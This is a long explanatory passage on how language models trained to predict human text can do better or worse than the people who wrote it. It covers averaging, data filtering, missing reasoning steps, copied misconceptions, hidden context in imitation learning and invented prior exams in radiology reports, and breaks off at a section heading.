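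A model's priors, the assumptions it brings to the data, might lead it to pick up a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Whether it used the cycle would then depend on the wording of the prompt. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, but if given the start of an observation record for that date, it might use the cycle and predict the position more accurately. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people this way.

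Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use to make judgments but can't explain. Many people can recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one. If a model learns to predict their judgments, a developer can use it to search for text those people would rate highly. Cunningham cites a summarising model trained on human ratings. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that the human writers may not have been aiming to meet the raters' criteria.

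The computer can also do worse than the people. In the model, this happens when people write down only part of what they have learned and the computer has to guess the rest. It also happens when people write about subjects they don't understand, because their guesses dilute what the experts wrote.

Cunningham defines "superhuman" in four ways. To see how they differ, suppose the correct answer to each of two questions is 100. Ann answers 100 and 140, and Ben answers 120 and 100. Ann's average squared error is 800, and Ben's is 200.

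| Definition | The computer's average squared error is no greater than | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual people's errors | 500 |
| Medium | the error of their averaged answers | 250 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | 200 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | 0 |

The strong definition is close to transcendence. Cunningham argues that reducing noise and combining specialists can meet the first three definitions, but that meeting the super-strong one requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. This seems right for specialisation, since a computer that always copied the best person on each question could only tie with that person. It is less clear for noise, because the averaged guess of 105 above is closer than either person's guess. But in a large crowd, someone will usually be closer than the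 average.

For some tasks, no one could observe super-strong performance. A sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so a model can't understand it better than everyone. Cunningham also notes that many tests use human labels as the correct answers, so they wouldn't show that a model had become better than the people who wrote the labels.

### Whether predicting people is harder than being one

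Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different argument in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, published in April 2023. He argues that predicting text can take more ability than its authors had. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write down 8,633 first. A model that predicts the rest of the line has to work out the factors from the product. For primes with hundreds of digits, no one knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

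Yudkowsky doesn't expect real models to predict the factors from the product, but a perfect model would, because the product determines them. It would write the same lines as the authors by factoring the product, which none of them could do.

Yudkowsky's other examples are more ordinary. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps no one could have predicted. People may spend hours or days on a text, while GPT-4 must predict each token in perhaps 200 successive steps of computation. A person can write a rap battle in an hour, but the loss rewards a model for getting the next word right immediately. He also compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes and play them correctly without being equally prone to them.

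Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that predicting internet text does not limit a model to human intelligence. But he rejected Yudkowsky's claim that the task is harder than being a human, because human brains also predict what they will sense, and that task has no upper limit either. What a system learns depends on its limited computing power and how it uses it. Predicting lottery numbers is extremely hard, but we can't infer anything about the people who try from that difficulty. Kulveit also thought that copying the process behind a systematic mistake is often the easiest way to predict it, and that a limited system would not use much of its capacity to predict random mistakes.

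Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected models to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but thought AI would transform the world well before then. He wanted to know whether, in the meantime, a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it. A model could predict the ending of a news story directly, or it could write out a person's reasoning about the story and reach an answer that way. To the extent that the second method works better, the model is relying on steps it copied from people. Christiano thought the second method was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks.

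He also gave an example of a very hard task from which we learn little about a model's ability. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without learning to do that.

These objections don't refute the narrow claim that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. How much a real model improves beyond that point is an empirical question. If Christiano is right about copied steps, models should be weaker where people rarely wrote their reasoning down. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that a child may learn addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word, but someone doing a sum follows the steps.

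A later reviewer of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* called the question of a model trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024", because developers were already using synthetic data and other kinds of training.

### Asking for better answers and rewarding them

A user can move a model away from its authors' average by changing the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains a passage that the author who is right 90% of the time is eight times as likely to have written as either of the other two. A perfect model then answers as if that author had written eight of every ten answers, which raises its score at temperature 1 from 60% to 81%. A prompt that only claims to come from an expert may help less, since people who aren't experts also make that claim.

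A user can also ask for a good result. In the discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, the commenter titotal argued that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play like a top human and would lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events, so if the training records named the winner first, a user could begin with "This is a game which white wins" and get superhuman play. titotal could not rule out that such a model would beat the best human, but still expected it to be far less efficient than Stockfish.

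Suppose that in some position 30% of players choose move A and win 80% of their games, while 70% choose move B and win 40%. Overall they win 52%. Move A appears in 46% of the games they won, so a model conditioned on winning plays A 46% of the time and wins about 58%. Low temperature instead lowers the win rate to 40%, because it makes the model always choose the more popular move B.

Shlomi had not tested his idea. Zhang and colleagues used records that put the result at the end, so a user could not prompt their models this way. They point instead to Decision Transformer, an earlier model that learned from sequences labelled with how well each one went. Users could get it to do better than the best sequence in its training data by asking for a higher score.

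Rewarding results goes further because a developer can repeat the process. Suppose the developer has the model play many games, trains it on the ones it wins, and repeats this with the new model. If the chances of winning after each move stay the same, every round doubles the odds of move A against move B. After five rounds the model plays A 93% of the time, although most of the original players preferred B. An unpopular move can become the model's usual choice as long as the model has some chance of playing it at the start.

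Developers can also train a chess network on judgments of how good moves are instead of records of what people played. According to *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), Ruoss and colleagues did this in 2024, using 15 billion data points to train a network to predict the value of each move. It reached a grandmaster-level rating against people online.

Not all post-training moves a model away from human averages. Cunningham notes that a model trained on answers written by paid workers still imitates people, but a smaller group of them, and that this training might make it worse at using what experts wrote. Training on human ratings can produce better answers than people write, but the model also learns the raters' mistakes. If 60% of raters share the misconception in the two-answer example and each prefers the answer they believe, training on their ratings will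 push the model's probability of giving the right answer from 40% towards zero.

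## Which human work becomes text, and what the text leaves out

People leave most of their work out of the text they publish. Suppose an accountant prepares 200 tax returns a year, answers clients' questions by phone and email, and occasionally writes an article about tax brackets for the firm's website. The returns and emails are confidential, and nobody writes down the phone calls. Only the articles can become training data, and only if a program collects them from the web and they pass the developer's filters.

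A perfect model of the collected text would explain tax brackets as well as an accountant does. But it might be no help to a client with missing receipts, and accountants spend much more of the year on problems like that than on explaining tax brackets.

### From the work to the training data

Some people who could reply to a question never write anything about it. If the taxpayers in the Tax Foundation's poll saw its tax bracket question on a forum, most of those who had said they did not know would probably not reply. If none of them did, their silence alone would raise the share of correct answers from 48% among the public to 59% among those who replied.

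Many tasks also produce no text, or produce text that only summarises them. In 2020 a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, gave the example of journalism in a discussion with Finnveden, whose post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected how far models like GPT-3 could improve. Before writing, a journalist has to choose what is newsworthy, find people to interview, judge which of them to trust and agree with them on how to use what they say. A newspaper archive contains the finished article but very little of this earlier work. Programming is at the other extreme, because the program is itself text and many programmers publish theirs.

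Much of the text people produce is hard to collect. Finnveden made rough estimates for 2020, when Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held a little under 1 trillion words. Google's search index might have held 10 to 100 times as much. Google Books had more than 40 million titles, or about 4 trillion words if each had 90,000, and YouTube videos contained about 1 trillion spoken words. Private emails and documents were available only to the companies that stored them. Developers have since used much more text than that version of Common Crawl held, including several times as much in Olmo 3's main training stage. But the estimates illustrate how much the average across authors depends on which text developers can access, since adding all the books would have given their authors about four times the weight of everyone in the crawl.

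Editing and publishing then remove mistakes. Suppose the accountant gets one in ten worked examples wrong in a first draft, and an editor catches four out of five of these errors. Only 2% of the published examples are wrong, so a perfect model of them makes a fifth as many mistakes as the accountant working alone. The model matches the accountant and editor working together, with as much time as they needed. Publication also favours successful work, since people have less reason to write up failed experiments or abandoned programs.

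Published pages also disappear. To build *FinePDFs*, a collection of 3 trillion tokens of text from PDF files, Hugging Face tried to download files again from addresses in old crawls. It expected more dead links in older crawls, but the proportion was much higher than it had anticipated.

Even when a web page survives, converting it to plain text can remove part of its content, often the equations. *Nemotron-cc-math* (2025) describes what it claims is the first method to reliably extract mathematics from web pages. The method produced a collection of 133 billion tokens, including a more strictly selected set of 52 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this text scored 4.8 to 12.6 percentage points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, than when trained on other collections. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of better extraction from that of better selection, but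 it suggests that earlier models learned some of their mathematics from damaged pages.

Developers discard most of the text they collect. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a program trained to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and other writing it considered good. Filters for a single subject can be much stricter. *Reproducing Finemath*, a community report on building a mathematics collection, describes a first filter that cut 400 billion tokens to 40 billion and a second that cut those to 10 billion, or 2.5% of the original. Text filtered this heavily no longer represents the average web author, but a much smaller group selected by the filter's criteria for quality.

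Developers usually remove duplicates too, which changes how much weight each author gets. Suppose nine websites carry copies of one article that gets tax brackets wrong, while three other articles get them right. A perfect model of these pages is wrong 75% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperatures near 0. If the developer keeps one copy of each article, the model is wrong 25% of the time at temperature 1 and never near 0.

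Finally, language models wrote some of the pages in recent crawls. Their share is hard to measure because detection programs miss some machine-written text and flag some human text. A perfect model would copy these pages too. If people get a question right 60% of the time, but 30% of the text about it is machine-written and right 95% of the time, a perfect model trained on that text will be right about 70% of the time. It will match the average accuracy of the text, which is higher than that of people.

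### When some people write more than others

If the 90% author from the earlier examples writes five times as much as each of the 60% and 30% authors, a perfect model at temperature 1 scores (5 × 90 + 60 + 30)/7, or about 77%, instead of the three authors' average of 60%.

The earlier formula for two authors extends to any number of them. Let *r* be an author's score and *v* the amount that author writes, divided by the average amount. Then:

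model's score at temperature 1 = mean of *r* + covariance of *v* and *r*

The covariance is the average, over authors, of (*v* − 1) times (*r* − mean of *r*). In the example it is 17 points, which raises the score from 60% to 77%. If the weakest author writes the most instead, the covariance is −17 points and the score falls to 43%.

| Author who writes five times as much | Model's score at temperature 1 | Near 0 |
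|---|---|---|
| The 90% author | 77% | 90% |
| The 60% author | 60% | 60% |
| The 30% author | 43% | 30% |

The last column shows the results if each author always gives the same answer to the same question. The answer of an author who wrote five-sevenths of the text is then always the most common, so lowering the temperature makes the model copy that author alone. In the bottom row, the model loses another 13 points as a result.

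The least informed people may well write the most about perpetual motion machines. Physicists regard the matter as settled and have little reason to write about it, but someone who believes they have built such a machine has a strong reason to write at length. Conspiracy theories and miracle cures probably follow the same pattern. On tax brackets, better-informed people write more, because explaining the rules is part of an accountant's job. The sign of the covariance can therefore differ by subject, and a single average for the whole web would be a poor guide to how well a model answers any particular question.

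### The missing working process

A published proof contains the steps that worked, in an order that makes them easy to follow. It omits the failed attempts and usually what led the author to the successful one. Web text also contains little about things that writers knew but didn't mention, or things too ordinary for anyone to write down.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. If *X* is the text and *Z* the thinking behind it, the probability of the text is a sum over all the thoughts that could have led to it:

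*p*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*Z*) *p*(*X*|*Z*)

A perfect model assigns the correct *p*(*X*) whether or not it represents the thoughts behind the text. A real model has to learn *p*(*X*) from limited text, and Ruan and colleagues expected this to be easier if the model could also read those thoughts.

One of their examples is a problem that asks for the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35. A page might give only the answer, 324. The missing thought is that consecutive squares *n*² and (*n* + 1)² differ by 2*n* + 1, so *n* is 17 and the larger square is 18². A model trained on this step can reuse it for other differences, whereas "324" alone helps with only one problem.

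Nobody had a record of what the writers were thinking, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, invent their thoughts. They split 480 million tokens of mathematical web text into passages of about eight sentences, and for each passage GPT-4o-mini wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to it. The researchers then continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the passages and the invented thoughts. The thoughts came before the passage about half the time, so TinyLlama learned to predict text from thoughts, and after it the rest of the time, so it also learned to infer thoughts from text.

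They compared this with several other ways of training on the same number of tokens, 8 billion. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and MMLU-STEM contains the science and mathematics questions from the test by Hendrycks and colleagues described earlier.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion different tokens of the same kind | 11.2% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
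| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% | 31.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% | 34.5% |
| Original text with invented thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

Adding thoughts to the original text helped more than adding nearly 17 times as much ordinary text. Some of that gain may reflect the mathematical ability of GPT-4o-mini, the much stronger model that wrote the thoughts. The paraphrases with reasoning provide a partial test of this, because the same model wrote them and they gave smaller gains. When the researchers paired the thoughts with the wrong passages, the model's score fell only to 22.4% on MATH, but to 20.2% on GSM8K. So part of the gain comes from matching the thoughts to the text they explain, but much of the rest may come from the stronger model.

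A second experiment relied less on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used its thoughts for an initial 240 million tokens, after which TinyLlama wrote its own for another 1.92 billion. It wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage, and the researchers picked one at random, giving each candidate a chance proportional to this weight:

*w* = *p*(*Z*) *p*(*X*|*Z*) / *q*(*Z*|*X*)

Here *q*(*Z*|*X*) is the probability that the model writes thought *Z* when shown the passage. The weight is higher for thoughts that are likely in themselves and make the passage easier to predict. Dividing by *q* corrects for the model proposing some thoughts more often than others. Suppose there are only two candidates, each with *p*(*Z*) = 0.01. With the first, the passage has a probability of 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, so the weight is 0.02. With the second, the passage has a probability of 0.05 and *q* is 0.05, so the weight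 is 0.01. The researchers would pick the first candidate two times out of three.

They then trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, had it write better ones and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, or four when the researchers also fine-tuned the models on that kind of problem. Each round's model beat models trained on the original text alone with the same amount of computation. But scores on GSM8K fell from round to round unless the researchers fine-tuned the models for it, possibly because training on so much mathematical text had made the models worse at ordinary language.

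The study used only one small model and mostly mathematical text. The thoughts are only guesses at what the writers were thinking. They can be useful for training without being accurate, so the experiments provide little evidence of how people write proofs. Recording people as they work would be a more direct way to find out.

### Checking and backtracking

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four parts of the missing process: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps), and backward chaining (working from the desired result towards the given facts).

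Their test was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding correct solutions. Both began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. From the start, Qwen had checked its work and backtracked far more often than Llama.

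To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on 1,000 worked games, written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed the habits. Llama then did as well as Qwen when trained with the same rewards as before. Solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers helped as much as correct ones. Solutions of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders didn't help, leaving Llama at 30 to 35%. This is good evidence that the habits mattered, at least in this game.

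The researchers then used a larger Qwen model to count the four habits in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two large collections of mathematical web pages. Verification and backtracking appeared infrequently, even though people constantly check and retry when they do mathematics. General web text may contain even less of both, but the study did not measure it.

A small amount of extra text made up for the shortage. The researchers selected documents that displayed the habits and had the larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, which came to 8.3 million tokens. Olmo 3's main training stage used about 700,000 times as many. After training on this text and then with rewards, Llama again did about as well as Qwen. It improved much less when the rewritten documents came from pages that hardly showed the habits. However, the researchers had also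 told the larger model to include the habits in the first set and not in the second. The experiment therefore shows that training on text rich in checking and backtracking works, but not that the original pages would have been enough.

As with the unpopular chess move, rewards can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes produces. If web text rarely shows people giving up a bad approach, a base model may almost never give one up, and its developer will have little to reward. Qwen and Llama were trained on different text, which may explain why Qwen had the habits and Llama didn't, but Gandhi and colleagues did not establish the cause.

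*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found a similar absence in a model's answers to programming problems by counting phrases such as "wait", "hold on" and "let me recheck". Before fine-tuning on reasoning examples, the answers contained some checking but no backtracking by this measure. Backtracking appeared within ten training steps, but by step 20 the answers were about 15 times as long and accuracy had dropped from 38% to 15%. Accuracy recovered later, as the answers became shorter and checking became more common in the correct ones. A model can evidently pick up the phrases before it learns to use them well.

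Counting phrases can also miss the behaviour itself. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one solution after another until one worked.

Researchers have since deliberately added invented thoughts to training text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) has a language model simulate an expert's thoughts about each document and adds them to it. The model writes more about difficult or valuable documents, so these make up a larger share of the training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) instead inserts thoughts at suitable points within a document and leaves the original words unchanged. Models trained this way learn from more than what people chose to publish, so the claim about a perfect model of human text doesn't directly apply to them.

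These studies support Christiano's suggestion that models rely on reasoning steps people wrote down. They don't weaken the argument about a perfect model, because such a model would predict the finished proof correctly with or without the failed attempts.

### When the likeliest continuation is another question

Even when the right answer is in the training text, a user may not get it by typing the question. Web pages often list exam questions one after another, with the answers on a different page. Suppose 100 pages contain a certain question, and 60 continue with another question, 30 with the right answer and 10 with a wrong one. Three-quarters of the people who answered were right, but a model that predicted this text perfectly would answer correctly only 30% of the time at temperature 1 if given just the question. Near temperature 0, it would almost always write another question.

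Finnveden argued that, in the limit, training would yield a perfect model of the average human in the data, which could match human performance on every task. The NLP researcher objected that the best possible predictor of text can still be far from the best at performing a task, because the two aims reward different outputs. Finnveden's claim might be true, the researcher said, if someone had brought people into rooms, given them randomly chosen instructions and a few examples, and recorded what they did. But a language model learns from found text, so it has to treat the instructions as part of some document and predict how that document continues.

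The usual remedy in 2020 was to put examples in the prompt. If the prompt contains several questions, each followed by its answer, the document is probably not a bare list of questions. In the example above, a prompt that completely ruled out such lists would raise the perfect model's score at temperature 1 from 30% to 75%, assuming the proportion of right to wrong answers stayed the same. The researcher accepted that adding examples worked remarkably well for GPT-3, but thought it replaced the developer's problem of choosing representative training examples with the user's problem of finding representative prompts. In unusual cases, the result might depend on unpredictable details of wording.

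Finnveden agreed that the problem of specifying a task would take work to solve, and did not expect a very powerful language model to automate any job from a description and ten examples. Neither was discussing today's assistants. Post-training on demonstrations teaches these assistants to follow a question with an answer, so they rarely respond to an exam question with another one. The objection still applies to base models, and to any claim about human performance that rests only on how well a model predicts text.

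Test designers can also avoid the problem in multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers. The model then can't lose marks for continuing with another question, but it can still favour an answer because people often write it.

### Copied misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, measures how often models repeat false beliefs they may have learned from people. Its questions invite common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. GPT-3 and other models of the time often gave the popular false answer, and within a family of models the larger ones generally gave fewer truthful answers. Larger models did better on most other tests. They may have done worse on this one because they are better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

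The test was harder on GPT-3 than on people, because its designers had used GPT-3 to remove many of the questions it answered correctly. GPT-3 was also more truthful when the prompt encouraged truthful answers, so some of its false answers reflected the kind of document it was continuing. A question about knuckles and arthritis may look more like the start of a page that repeats the myth than the start of a medical article.

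The larger models' disadvantage did not last once developers began to rely on post-training. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but post-training improved it greatly. The questions were already public, so later scores may partly reflect models having seen them. Still, the base model's improvement after post-training suggests that it had already learned many of the right answers and had been repeating the popular ones because people write them.

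## Acting on text written by people who knew more

A model can match human text perfectly and still do worse than the people who wrote it once it has to act. Writers choose their words partly from information the model doesn't have, such as what they learned from a scan, a phone call or a look inside a box. A reader may not notice when the model invents such facts, but someone who acts on them may find that they are false.

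### Two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with a simple game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

Half the records therefore read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize". A perfect model of them gives each box a probability of 50%, and after either choice it gives "prize" a probability of 100%. Its loss is one irreducible bit for the choice of box and zero for the contents. If the model writes a whole record by itself, no judge can tell that record from a real one.

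Now suppose a program opens whichever box the model names. The model wins 50% of its games, while the expert wins 100%. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the boxes are equally probable. Asking for a winning record, as Shlomi suggested for chess, doesn't help either, because the expert won every recorded game. The proof that a perfect model performs as well as its authors doesn't apply, because it assumes that they all get the same input, and the expert's input included the location of the prize while the model's didn't.

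After naming box 1, the model also predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the true probability is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The model gives its own random pick, which is not evidence, the same weight as the expert's choice of box 1, which was proof that the prize was there.

### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning means updating a probability by Bayes' rule after observing something. Let *θ* be the box with the prize and *a* the box someone opens. For an observer who watches the expert open box 1:

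P(*θ* = 1 | *a* = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's chances of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. A model that picks without knowing has a chance of ½ in both cases, which gives:

P(*θ* = 1 | do(*a* = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The notation do(*a*) marks an intervention, an action that comes from outside the process that produced the records. It breaks the link between the location of the prize and the choice of box, so the choice is not evidence of the location. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

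A language model conditions on the whole passage, including the parts it wrote, as if a person had written all of it, because people wrote the passages it was trained on. This is harmless when the passage contains all the information the author used. If each record began by stating where the prize was, the choice of box would add no information, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The same is true of a sum when all the numbers are on the page.

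Intervening would correct the model's estimate of its chances in the two-box game, but it wouldn't help the model win, because the model would still have to guess. The corrected estimate becomes valuable when the model has more decisions to make.

### How a model gets stuck

Ortega and colleagues also describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The records show only the pulls and the payouts. Suppose a model of these records pulls one arm once. The probability that this arm is the best then depends on how the model treats its own pull:

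| How the model treats its pull | Before the pull | After no payout | After a payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the expert's (conditioning) | 20% | 33% | 82% |
| As its own (intervening) | 20% | 8% | 43% |

With conditioning, even a failed pull doubles the odds that the arm is the best one, relative to any other arm. The failure divides those odds by three, but the pull itself multiplies them by six, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. Repeated failures on the same arm therefore keep raising its odds, and the model tends to settle on an arm it happened to try early, whatever the payouts.

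In three games of 20 rounds, the conditioning model settled on a wrong arm twice. The intervening model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three of its games. These runs are weaker evidence than the arithmetic because there are few of them, and because in one the model pulls the same arm 18 times in a row. That would happen about 1 time in 10,000 if no arm ever had more than a 60% chance of being pulled.

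In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game 100 times for each combination of settings. In some settings, the model that treated its own pulls as the expert's kept repeating its first choice and was right only one time in five, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. Small changes in the settings could determine whether the model succeeded, and it succeeded more often when the expert was less reliable. The odds above suggest a reason, since a failed pull would count against the arm if Ortega and colleagues' expert pulled the best arm less than 43% of the time.

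Swamy and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A learner trained only on the expert's records did worse when it was also shown its last five steps, even though this history should have helped it work out the target. It did worse because it tended to repeat its previous actions.

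A conversation has the same structure, because it mixes the user's words with the model's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it to tacos and the assistant agrees, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. People who write about a menu have usually seen it, so a model trained on their text treats its own earlier sentence as if someone who had seen the menu wrote it. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm from this when the user's words already reveal most of the context, as they would if the customer pasted in the menu.

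### Why more records do not help

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose needs an expert who is present during training. At each step the model predicts the expert's action and then takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows the context, shows what they would have done at that point. Training scores the model on the expert's answer, but the game continues from the model's action. Ortega and colleagues show that, for a flexible enough model, the lowest loss then gives these probabilities:

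P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

In the gambling game, the expert keeps favouring arm 1 no matter how often the model pulls arm 3, so the model learns that its own pulls are not evidence of which arm is best.

Old records can't replace the expert. If the expert pulled arm 1 in a record but the model pulls arm 3, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a record that begins with arm 3 doesn't solve the problem, because arm 3 was probably the best arm in that game. Having more records doesn't change this.

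Records that state what the writer knew would solve this problem. A developer who knew the best arm in every game could work out how often each arm gives a reward when it is or isn't the best, and from that what the model should infer after any pull. Some controlled studies record what participants saw, but web pages rarely record what their writers saw.

Imitation can sometimes succeed despite hidden context. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test that uses a diagram of what influences what to determine whether the expert's records are enough to imitate the expert. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner that interacts during training can match the expert's average performance in the long run if its observations eventually reveal the context and it can recover from early mistakes. The two-box game allows only one pick, so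 training would not raise the model's score above 50% unless the model could look first.

### Compounding error

Imitators also fail when their mistakes take them into situations the demonstrations rarely cover, even if no context is hidden from them. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of careful drivers and occasionally drifts towards the edge of the road. Careful drivers are rarely there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and one mistake leads to others.

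Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as:

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*

*J* is the expected total cost of a task with *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. *ε* is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. The bound holds however well or badly the learner does in other situations.

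In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain this quadratic growth by supposing that one mistake ruins every step from then on. If a task has *T* steps and the chance of a mistake at each is *ε*, the first mistake comes at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1) and ruins *T* − *t* + 1 steps. When *ε* is 0.1%, a task of 100 steps loses 4.9 steps on average and one of 200 steps loses 18.8, nearly four times as many.

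To limit the damage, Ross and colleagues use a method called DAgger. They let the learner act, then ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches and add the answers to the training data. With enough rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by roughly *uTε*, where *T* is the length of the task, *ε* now measures mistakes in the situations the learner reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over. When the expert can recover quickly, *u* is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

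Researchers have since disagreed about how serious the problem is. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with a limited number of demonstrations, the learner's error sometimes has to grow with the square of the length, even if the learner can question the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, are more optimistic about learners trained, like language models, on the cross-entropy loss. They show that the error grows only in proportion to length if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner can represent the expert's behaviour with one rule for all steps. In their small experiments on generating text, length made little difference to how well the model imitated, though the results were less clear than in their simulated control tasks.

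These penalties disappear for a perfect model that sees everything the expert saw. It chooses each action with the same probability as the expert in every situation the expert meets, so it never enters unfamiliar ones. When the situation determines the expert's choice, *ε* is zero and so is the extra term in the bound.

Hidden context prevents *ε* from reaching zero. In the two-box game, the perfect model disagrees with the expert half the time, so *ε* is ½. With one step, the bound allows an extra cost of ½, and the model's extra cost is exactly ½. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks as a learner gets better at predicting the expert, but the error from hidden context remains "no matter how expressive the agent model is".

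### A diagnosis written after a scan

Suppose 100 patients have the same cough and fever. Their doctors look at chest X-rays and correctly diagnose 30 with pneumonia and 70 with bronchitis. The doctors' notes record each patient's symptoms and diagnosis but not the X-ray.

Given only a new patient's symptoms, a perfect model of these notes writes "pneumonia" 30% of the time and "bronchitis" 70% of the time at temperature 1. Its diagnosis is right in 58% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Near temperature 0 it always writes "bronchitis", which is right 70% of the time but misses every case of pneumonia. After writing "pneumonia", the model may describe an X-ray that nobody took. It then recommends treatment as confidently as a doctor who had seen the infection, although the chance that the patient has pneumonia is still 30%.

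A careful doctor without an X-ray would order one. Notes written by doctors who already had the X-ray hardly ever suggest that. Other medical texts do, and a prompt that resembled them might get the better answer. But a model that imitates well-informed people will often act without first seeking the information they had.

Radiology reports are a real example. *VividMed* (2024) explains that radiologists often refer to earlier scans and the patient's history, so models trained on their reports but given only one image invent such references. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite a report that calls a collapsed lung "new from prior exam" when the input contains no prior exam.

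Kang and colleagues tested whether supplying the context would help. They first trained three medical language models that also accept images, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on single chest X-rays and the matching reports. They then trained the models with the context the radiologists had: other views, the reason for the scan, the technique and up to two earlier studies. One model wrote conclusions with only the reason for the scan as context, because training it with the rest failed.

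With context, scores for agreement with the radiologists' reports rose by 2.3 to 4.2 points on detailed findings and by 1.3 to 7.1 points on conclusions. Kang and colleagues also report that invented comparisons fell by 12.2% in findings and 18.0% in conclusions. Some of the gain in agreement may come from having more images. The drop in invented comparisons is more direct evidence that missing context causes them. Kang and colleagues didn't test whether the models then treated their own invented statements as evidence.

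Developers can also remove references to earlier exams. *VividMed* used another language model to delete them from the training reports, because most datasets don't contain all the context. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) instead trains the model to prefer reports without them. Either method may stop a model from describing a collapsed lung as new, but the model still can't determine whether the collapse is new.

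### What tools, retrieval and rewards change

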